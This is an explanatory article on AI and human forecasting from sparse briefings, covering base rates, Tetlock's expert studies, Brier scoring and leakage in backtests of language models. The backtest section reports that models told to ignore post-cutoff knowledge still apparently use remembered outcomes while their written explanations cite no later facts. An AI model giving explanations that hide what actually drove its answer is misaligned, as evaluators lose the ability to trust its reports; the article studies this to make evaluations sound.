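# Forecasting from sparse briefings: background knowledge and base rates in AI forecasts

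## What a forecaster has to work with: the briefing, background knowledge and base rates

Probabilistic forecasting means stating how likely a future event is as a number, such as a 20% chance of rain tomorrow or a 65% chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate in June. Weather services, bookmakers and intelligence analysts do it. In recent years researchers have also asked for such forecasts from large language models, computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Asked whether an event will happen by a given date, a model returns a probability, which anyone can compare with the outcome once the date has passed.

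The best of these models now forecast well when they have good access to information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) put 287 questions to eight recent models. On the 54 questions that had a matching contract on Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading models did about as well as the market price when they could search news archives and the web. Without search, all eight did worse than the market.

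A sparse briefing is a short text about a question, given to a forecaster who cannot look anything else up. For example, an analyst may get one page before a meeting, or an AI model may get a few news snippets along with the question.

Take an invented case. It is 1 March, and someone asks whether a national parliament will pass a water services bill by 30 June. The briefing is three sentences long. The prime minister has called the bill a priority, a newspaper has run the headline "Government vows to pass water bill before summer", and a committee held its first hearing in February. The forecaster can use:

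- The briefing itself, meaning the vow, the headline and the hearing.
- Background knowledge, which is what the forecaster knew before reading the briefing. It might include the fact that a bill needs a vote in two chambers, or that the government's majority is thin. For a model, background knowledge is what it learned in training. It runs out at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing, so a model may know the rules of the chamber and not know that the government lost its majority last autumn.
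- The base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. Suppose that, of all the bills that had reached this stage by 1 March in the past twenty years, 10% became law by the end of June. Those past bills are the reference class, the set of cases from which the forecaster counts.

The briefing sometimes includes the base rate, but more often the forecaster has to reconstruct it from background knowledge. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats a model's choice among sources as observable behaviour. The model may retrieve documents, reason for itself, defer to someone else's probability or rely on the historical record.

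### Expert, novice and formula

An expert uses knowledge of how such institutions work to interpret the briefing. On the water bill, the expert knows that prime ministers make similar vows about many bills, and looks for a date for the final vote. The briefing gives none, so the expert stays close to the base rate of 10%. A novice relies on the headline and forecasts 70%. A forecaster who behaves like a formula ignores the briefing and forecasts 10% for every such bill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared human experts with students given short briefings and with formulas of this kind.

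A single forecast rarely shows whether the forecaster is behaving like a novice, a formula or an expert. For example, the expert and the formula agree whenever the briefing is worthless. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the briefing and see how the forecast changes. A novice's forecasts change a lot with the story and hardly at all with a stated rate. In *The outside view*, Collins describes this pattern in an experiment on medical treatments. Only 39% of participants chose a treatment that worked for 90% of patients when it came with a story about a patient for whom it had failed, while 78% chose one that worked for 30% when it came with a success story. A formula's forecasts don't change when news arrives. An expert's forecasts change a lot in response to some news and very little in response to other news, and the large changes turn out to be justified.

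Models make both kinds of error. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes two forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model used agentic search, meaning it ran its own searches and chose each one based on the results of the last.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new national strike of at least seven days between mid-October and the end of 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president had said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The model gave a probability of 72%. No such strike followed; the union suspended its action and signed an agreement with the government in December. At the same press conference, the president had also said that the union would meet again before deciding on anything further. The model found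 this statement in its research but left it out of its final reasoning. That is close to the novice's error, though the model did have a base rate of sorts, since it also cited past warning strikes that had led to longer ones. A stronger forecasting system that Liptay and colleagues built gave 30%, citing instead the union's usual practice of giving the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike.

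The other question, a real version of the water bill, was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on the circular economy (recycling and reuse) by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly put the bill on its agenda that year without voting, and the model gave it a 30% chance, mainly because of that record. The house approved it on 29 October. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the government wanted something to show there. None of the model's 17 searches in that run mentioned the summit. In a second run the model found the summit but still gave only 35%. Here the model behaved like the formula. The same model made both errors, so the three labels describe particular forecasts better than they describe forecasters.

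Wang and colleagues found that several newer models also made the novice's error. They gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch window relayed on social media, than to a newer official statement. They seem to have weighted a report's detail more heavily than its source or date.

### Inside view and outside view

The distinction between the details of a case and the record of similar cases is much older than language models. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to it. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished textbook. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

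He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox rated this team slightly below average compared with the others, yet his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took eight years, and the ministry never used it.

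Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the team's approach, forecasting from the details of the case, the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view. Fox had the background knowledge he needed for the outside view, but he didn't use it until someone asked a question that called for it. Likewise, a language model may well have seen the relevant history in training and still not use it.

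Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports an experiment with a similar result. New university students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, which both groups already knew, and that group's average rating was 20% lower.

Kahneman considers it a fluke that the book took eight years, which was within Fox's range. He argues for the outside view on general grounds, because it gives a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts from there.

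Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, turn this into a procedure, reference class forecasting, with five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the case.
2. Collect the outcomes of the past cases and lay them out as a distribution.
3. Judge by intuition where the present case falls in that distribution.
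4. Estimate how well such intuitive judgments have matched outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average of the class, and move it further the lower that correlation is.

In their example, planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways have cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. The forecast would be $7 billion, the formula's answer, if the correlation were 0, and the planners' $4 billion if it were 1.

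Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had budgeted £255 million plus a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. An independent review compared the project with a reference class of 46 rail projects and put the likely cost at £357 million. It estimated that the client would need a budget of £400 million to cut the risk of an overrun to 20%.

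Forecasting from base rates has two weak points: no fixed rule determines the choice of reference class, and the method assumes that the future will resemble the record. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent. The method failed in a milder way for the Brazilian bill, where a real record existed but the summit had changed the conditions that produced it.

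### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts, in a version that runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures. He wanted a score that forecasters could not game. A forecaster who gives only 0s and 1s without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself", and one with no skill at all does best by forecasting the usual rate of rain.

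The other measures are easiest to understand with an example. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 turn out yes. The questions fall into two groups of 50, one with 5 yeses and the other with 25.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the base rate | 30% and 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
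| Informed | 10% and 50% | 0.170 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Overconfident | 0% and 90% | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.21 |

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. Calibration error measures the gap. The overconfident forecaster is off by 10 percentage points on one group and 40 on the other, so the average error is 25 points, or 0.25. Wang and colleagues calculate calibration error this way, after sorting forecasts into ten bins.

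Refinement is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. Here it is the average squared distance between each group's true rate (10% or 50%) and the overall 30%, which is 0.04. Liptay and colleagues compare a forecaster without refinement to a meteorologist who always gives London's average chance of rain and never looks at a radar. The meteorologist's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

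The Brier skill score measures improvement over always forecasting the base rate. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base-rate score, which for the informed forecaster is 1 − 0.170/0.210, or 0.19. A negative skill score means the forecaster would have done better to repeat the base rate. A verification guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) explains that this correction matters because the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. If something happens 2% of the time, always forecasting 2% gives a Brier score of about 0.02.

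Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the record justifies. The overconfident forecaster in the table tells the two groups apart as well as the informed one, but does worse than the base rate alone. Real models can also be similar in accuracy but differ in calibration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18 when they could search, but calibration errors of 0.058 and 0.110.

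### What a headline is worth

The water bill's base rate of 10% is 1:9 in odds, meaning one bill passes for every nine that fail. Suppose a "government vows" headline appears for 60% of the bills that pass and 30% of those that fail, so it is twice as likely for a bill that will pass. Out of 100 bills, 10 pass and 6 of those have the headline, while 90 fail and 27 of those have it. So 6 of the 33 bills with the headline pass, or about 18%. In odds, the same calculation is a single multiplication, 1:9 times 2, which gives 2:9.

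A reader who forgets the base rate and starts from 50% has odds of 1:1. Doubling those odds to account for the headline gives 2:1, or 67%. The reader weighed the headline correctly, so the error comes entirely from the starting point.

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. With q at 2/11, the right forecast scores 0.149, the base rate alone scores 0.155, and the 67% forecast, which ignores the base rate, scores 0.384. The penalty for ignoring the base rate is about 35 times the penalty for ignoring the news.

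This depends on the headline being weak evidence. The table keeps the base rate at 10% and varies how much more likely the news is if the bill will pass than if it won't.

| Weight of the news | Right forecast | Score of the right forecast | Score of the bare base rate (10%) | Score when starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.384 |
| 4 times | 31% | 0.213 | 0.256 | 0.455 |
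| 9 times | 50% | 0.250 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 30 times | 77% | 0.178 | 0.625 | 0.217 |

Ignoring the news and ignoring the base rate are equally bad mistakes when the news is just strong enough to bring the right forecast to 50%. When the news is stronger than that, ignoring it is worse. A report that a bill's final vote is on tomorrow's agenda and that the opposition will support it could well have a weight of 30, and a forecaster who still answers 10% because few bills pass is ignoring nearly all the useful information.

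When events are more common, weaker news is enough for a reader who ignores the base rate to do better than the bare base rate. With a base rate of 40%, a headline of weight 2 makes the right forecast 57%. A reader who starts from 50% says 67% and expects a score of 0.254, which is better than the 0.274 for the bare base rate. Novices who start from 50% will therefore score poorly on a set of questions about rare events, and formulas that use only the base rate will score poorly on a set of evenly balanced questions with strong news, even if the forecasters behave identically on both sets.

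In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the weight of 2 or 30 from background knowledge, because neither the headline nor the base rate includes it. This requires some idea of how often governments make such vows about bills that then fail to pass. Without that knowledge, a forecaster can do the multiplication correctly and still be far off.

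## Tetlock's test of experts, briefly briefed students and base-rate formulas

In the mid-1980s Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts and scoring them. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he wrote with three co-authors, calls the project the first large-scale exercise of its kind in geopolitics.

Tetlock wanted a way of scoring experts that no political camp could dismiss. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, he describes putting "large numbers of questions about large numbers of cases" to many experts, so that the accidents of any single case would cancel out. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and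 that by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them. The economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists he recruited answered anonymously. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field.

Each question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so someone who expected middling growth might write 2, 6 and 2. The three ratings per question probably explain why Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discussed the study in 2011, gives a figure of about 28,000 predictions, roughly a third of the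 larger total.

Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the same idea as refinement.

### Who beat whom

He compared six kinds of forecaster:

- specialists answering questions in their own field
- "dilettantes", who were the same sort of professionals answering outside their field
- undergraduates at Berkeley, who received a short briefing
- a "chimp" throwing darts, meaning equal odds on all three outcomes
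- simple rules, such as repeating the base rate or assuming that the recent trend will continue
- statistical models that forecast a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities

The statistical models came first by a wide margin, followed by the simple rules. Specialists and dilettantes performed about equally, only slightly better than the chimp, and the students finished last. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* lists among its topics why Berkeley undergraduates forecast worse than dart-throwing chimps. Collins calls their performance "truly woeful".

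Reviewers of the book agree more on this order than on the size of the gaps, which they describe in words rather than scores. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the experts frequently did worse than equal odds. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, that the average forecaster barely beat the chimp, and beat or tied some of the algorithms but lost badly to the better ones. So the experts may have matched the crudest rules, but they did not match extrapolation. Tetlock told Edge (2015), a website that publishes conversations with scientists, that on questions about five years ahead hardly anyone does appreciably better than the chimp, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

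A person with a briefing can easily do worse than a forecast of equal odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that on a large set of three-way questions things stay the same 60% of the time, get worse 20% of the time and get better 20% of the time. Forecasts are scored with the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes.

| Forecaster | Same | Worse | Better | Average score |
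|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the base rate | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Expects somewhat too much change | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Equal odds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Takes an alarming briefing at face value | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.88 |

A one-page briefing on a country tends to focus on its troubles, so a student who doesn't know how often such troubles pass will understandably expect the worst. Tetlock's "chimp" strategy also ignores base rates, but it assigns equal probability to every possible outcome.

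The second row is close to what Tetlock found among professionals. LeCompte reports that they gave too high a probability to change and too low a probability to the status quo. Specialists did this more than dilettantes, and they also overpredicted rare events more. A rule that always predicts "same as before" never overestimates change, which largely explains how a rule that uses no knowledge of politics could beat people who had studied it for years.

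### What the knowledge was good for

Among the human forecasters, more expertise did not bring more accuracy past a low threshold. The students were much less accurate than the dilettantes, who differed little from the specialists. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) likewise summarises the book as showing that dilettantes were no less accurate than experts. Tschoegl and Armstrong say the same of about a dozen smaller studies that Armstrong reviewed in 1980.

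Tetlock's results suggest that general knowledge helps a forecaster a great deal and specialist knowledge adds little. An economist who works on Latin America knows that governments usually survive their crises and that growth rates seldom jump, which also helps with a question about Poland. A student who has only read the briefing on Poland lacks this background. For the water bill in the previous section, the dilettante would be someone who has never followed that parliament but has watched many governments promise laws.

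People weren't randomly assigned to be students or professionals, so this comparison calls for some caution. The dilettantes were older, had years of practice in weighing political claims, and had volunteered for a forecasting study as professionals. Part of their lead over the students could come from judgment or effort rather than knowledge. Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake, so they probably gave many answers off the top of their heads. That would hurt the specialists most, since they had the most to gain from looking something up or building a model.

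Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, offers one explanation for why extra years in a field improved forecasts so little. He argues that experts have an unusual store of facts, but that nothing in their training teaches them how to turn those facts into predictions. This fits the case of Seymour Fox, who knew how long curriculum projects take and still forecast about two years, like everybody else.

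A second explanation is that knowledge raised experts' confidence faster than their accuracy. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that overconfidence was the book's major finding. When experts were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. On yes/no questions, that gap adds an average of 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the ordinary Brier score of such forecasts, as much as the informed forecaster in the previous section gained over the base rate.

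Experts are also better than outsiders at imagining how something could come about, and this can mislead them. Tetlock had some experts work through detailed scenarios about Quebec's possible separation from Canada. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. After he split those outcomes into branches (who wins which election, how the referendum goes, whether there is a recession), the average total was 1.58. Each branch sounded plausible, and the forecasters assigned it a probability without lowering those of the others. LeCompte notes that more detail made the effect worse. It was also greater for experts than for dilettantes, and greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo.

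How people used their knowledge mattered more than how much they had. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and combine them. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from failed forecasts. Tetlock compared how far experts' views moved after a failure with how far they should have moved under Bayes' theorem, the odds arithmetic used for the headline in the previous section. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. For example, if an expert's own stated odds implied that their confidence in a theory should fall from 80% to 60%, a typical fox would drop to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%. When forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%.

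The scenario exercise confused the foxes most. Their probabilities summed to 2.09 on average instead of 1, and afterwards they forecast no better than the hedgehogs. Open-mindedness helps people weigh conflicting evidence, but it also makes them easier to sway with a plausible story. Even the most fox-like experts forecast much less accurately than the statistical models.

### Caplan's objection

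The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), admired Tetlock's book but thought it unfair to experts. Tetlock's questions had to pass what his appendix calls the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argued that the typical expert in the field decides which questions are dumb, so the test removed questions on which experts agree, such as whether Switzerland will still be a republic in five years. On Caplan's reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but did not show that they are wrong about the core of their subject.

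Collins reports that the other half of the objection concerns the answer ranges. Someone had to decide that the sensible possibilities were growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. The chimp was never offered an absurd option, such as growth of a million per cent, so its evenly split odds always relied on an informed person's knowledge.

If each question in the invented example had two more outcomes, both absurd, the chimp would put 20% on each of the five, and its average score would worsen from 0.67 to 0.80. The expert in the second row would give the new outcomes a 0% chance and stay at 0.64, so the expert's lead over the chimp would grow from 0.03 to 0.16. But the base-rate rule also gives 0% to outcomes that have never occurred, so it would stay at 0.56, still 0.08 ahead of the expert.

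Caplan is right, then, that "barely better than a chimp" is a poor measure of how much experts know, since students given the same questions and ranges did worse than equal odds. But his objection doesn't show that experts can beat the simple rules, because both would do well on easy questions and the rules did better on the hard ones. Collins accepts the point about the chimp but also thinks extrapolation is the fair baseline. It is still unclear whether there is a large body of questions, neither trivial nor controversial, on which specialists would beat both the rules and the dilettantes. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Caplan's post that he hoped someone would test this.

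In his book, Tetlock already tried scores that adjust for the difficulty of the questions. LeCompte reports that these scores helped both foxes and hedgehogs but left the foxes ahead. Difficult questions therefore don't explain why hedgehogs did worse than foxes, but this doesn't answer Caplan's version of the complaint. When Knowledge at Wharton asked Tetlock in 2017 whether expert political judgment exists, he said it does. He thinks experts are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting, even though they often act as if they were.

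Caplan also feared that people hostile to expertise would seize on the book, and some did. In *Putting political experts to the test*, Buturovic (2010) concluded from the experts' failure to predict even broad ranges of growth that technocracy is worse than putting the chimps in charge. Tetlock recalls that Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned for leaving the European Union, cited the findings as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side. Neither use fits the results well, because the forecasters who knew least finished last and the formulas that beat the experts were built on historical data.

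### Teaching forecasters to use comparison classes

A short lesson might help people who know enough to work out a base rate but don't do it. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, were able to test this in a forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, was one of five from universities, and it won. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues name training as one of five reasons for the win, along with picking talented people, putting forecasters in teams, grouping the best ones together and combining forecasts by algorithm.

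*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the training experiment. Volunteers came from professional societies, alumni associations, research centres and blogs, and the researchers randomly assigned them to training or no training. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies cared about, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. They could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and their score on it was averaged over every day it was open.

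About two-thirds of these people had done some graduate study, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that the project's forecasters were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. In Tetlock's earlier terms, they were closest to the dilettantes, not to novices. Their task included finding good information, so they weren't limited to a sparse briefing.

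The training took no more than an hour. In the first year there were two versions. The probabilistic reasoning version taught forecasters to find a comparison class and its base rate, examine historical trends carefully, average different estimates, use mathematical models where they exist, and watch for common biases. The scenario thinking version taught them to question their assumptions, identify what drives events, and sketch best and worst cases while keeping their probabilities consistent. From the second year, everyone in the training group got a combination of the two.

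In the four years, the untrained forecasters had average Brier scores of 0.42, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.38, on Brier's original scale. Those with probability training, or the later combination, had 0.38, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.35, which made them 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% more accurate. Training improved both calibration and discrimination by reducing overconfidence.

That is a good improvement for less than an hour's training, and random assignment makes it hard to explain away. The analysis excludes everyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, so it covers only people who kept forecasting. Among them, trained and untrained people made about the same number of forecasts. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself significantly improve scores, but people who revised their forecasts on the same question more often tended to score better.

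Chang and colleagues use the Iraq war to show why a comparison class is useful. In 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues count 26 of 194 countries (about 13%) as having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 3 of 18 in the Middle East (about 17%). They found no sign in the assessments that anyone had considered such a rate. There was also specific evidence about Iraq, but moving from 17% (odds of 1:5) to 95% (19:1) takes evidence 95 times as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. Asking whether fragmentary reports were that strong might have made the analysts hesitate.

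From the third year, the checklist was called CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters stand for principles of reasoning, and the last four for things to bear in mind about politics. In the fourth year, when the trained forecasters explained a forecast, they ticked the principles they had relied on, so Chang and colleagues could match the principles to scores.

| Letter | Principle | Explanations citing it | Average score |
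|---|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| H | Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| S | Select the right questions, or the right effort for each | 330 | 0.26 |
| K | Know the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
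| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | 531 | 0.63 |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans | 400 | 0.40 |

Trained forecasters who ticked nothing averaged 0.37, and the untrained group averaged 0.49. Forecasts that used comparison classes had by far the best scores, but comparison classes appear in only 580 of the 6,714 explanations from trained forecasters, fewer than one in eleven. Even people who had just learned to start from a base rate mostly reported doing something else, usually looking for information.

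The table shows which principles correlated with accuracy, but the forecasters chose which ones to tick. Good forecasters may have ticked C more often, or ticked it on questions with an obvious record to consult. Post-mortems probably scored poorly because people write them after a forecast has gone wrong. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles played no role. Their first-year result supports this caution, since scenario training, which did not centre on base rates, improved scores by 11%, about as much as probability training. That is surprising after the Quebec exercise, though this time the training included keeping the probabilities consistent.

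When Chang and colleagues left out P and O and compared the checklist's remaining principles, the reasoning principles were associated with better scores, while the political ones made no detectable difference. The gains from training were also smaller in the two years after KNOW joined the course (6% and 7%, down from 10% to 12%), though the questions and many of the forecasters had changed by then. As with Tetlock's specialists and dilettantes, these already well-informed people seem to have gained more from better ways to use what they knew than from more advice about politics.

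## Backtests: telling background knowledge from memory of the outcome

Tetlock collected his experts' forecasts and then waited for the outcomes. Researchers who test language models seldom want to wait that long, so they usually run a backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, limit the model to information available before the outcome, and score its answers immediately. The method fails if information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data or the documents it retrieves.

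A model that saw the outcome in training can look just like an expert. Suppose the water bill passed, and a model faintly remembers articles about the new law. It might forecast 60% and cite the committee hearing and the prime minister's vow as reasons. An expert moves away from the base rate when the case warrants it, but this model would move toward the true outcome whatever the briefing contained.

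### Why thin briefings make it worse

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate how much remembering an outcome improves a model's Brier score. They assume that the memory moves the forecast part of the way from the value the model would otherwise give towards the true outcome. If the Brier score on a question is b without the memory, and the memory closes a share w of the distance, the score falls to (1 − w)²b, an improvement of b × w(2 − w). A forecast that moves halfway to the outcome therefore gets 75% of the improvement from full recall.

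The gain also grows with b, so memory of the outcome helps most where the honest forecast is poor. In an invented set of questions, for example, a thin briefing supports well-calibrated forecasts of 40% or 60%, and a full briefing supports well-calibrated forecasts of 10% or 90%.

| Briefing | Honest score | Score with half a memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Full | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.068 |

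A model that half remembers the outcome scores better on the thin briefing than one with no memory of it does on the full briefing (0.060 against 0.090). Anyone reading the scores would mistake this memory for excellent background knowledge.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on text that included news-style documents about 988 resolved questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, training on the outcomes improved the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted an even larger gain.

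### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, using nine models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so the answers could have been in any of the models' training data. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, they would do about equally well on both groups.

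The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, apparently without the instruction. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The newer questions were hardly more difficult in themselves, since Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one in each question's first two weeks.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember elections and wars more strongly because of heavy news coverage. That would make geopolitical questions, the kind Tetlock asked, the least safe to backtest this way.

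Three of the nine models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They forecast well on the newer questions, but with the instruction in place their remaining gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the other six. Asking all nine models to reason step by step widened the gaps to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no fact from after the permitted date, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end in lasting ceasefires within a year. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could easily have written the same, so the explanation alone can't show whether the model remembered it.

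The instruction changes what a model writes without removing anything it has learned. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, add that some training text is undated, so a model may be unable to tell which of its knowledge to set aside. When they told models to forget everything after a certain date, the models complied about 82.5% of the time if asked directly about later events, but only about 19.2% of the time if a later event merely influenced the answer. For instance, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models tended to answer 2021, when the Games took place after a pandemic delay. Most forecasting questions are of this indirect kind.

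Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% to 70%. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted a switch as success, so a model could work out which answer it was supposed to give. A model asked for a probability has no such answer to work out.

Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions from 51% to 66%, whereas adding "Let's think step by step" cut it to 25%.

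### How much of the gap is memory?

Memory of outcomes may not explain all of the gap that Li and colleagues measured. One of their checks used questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek may have remembered the answers, but its later training data would also have included more about the events leading up to them.

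Zhang and Stadie show that such recent knowledge matters. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have seen an outcome. Four of the five still did better, relative to the crowd's forecast, on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff would have wrongly suggested leakage in all four.

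They propose looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff instead, because background knowledge goes stale gradually, while memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. Li and colleagues found jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff, though they looked only at quarterly averages. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, using live forecasts from earlier OpenAI models as the baseline. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with models from other companies, they found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but that test could easily have missed leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

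### What comes in through search

A model with no memory of the outcome may still find it online. Backtests with search usually rely on the search engine's date filter, and El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well that works. They searched for material on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, asking Google and DuckDuckGo only for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade what came back. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave the answer away. They found four ways this happens:

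- Someone updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which settled a question from 2021 about North Korea.
- An old article carries new links. A 2016 article had a box of related stories, one of them about a North Korean launch in December 2023.
- The date is wrong. A page whose stated last update was in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
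- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which all but answers whether there would be one by 2024.

The leaks had a large effect. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. It scored 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with an average of 74 documents without leaks. With only the pages that leaked strongly, about five per question, its score improved to 0.108. The questions were chosen for having leaks, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

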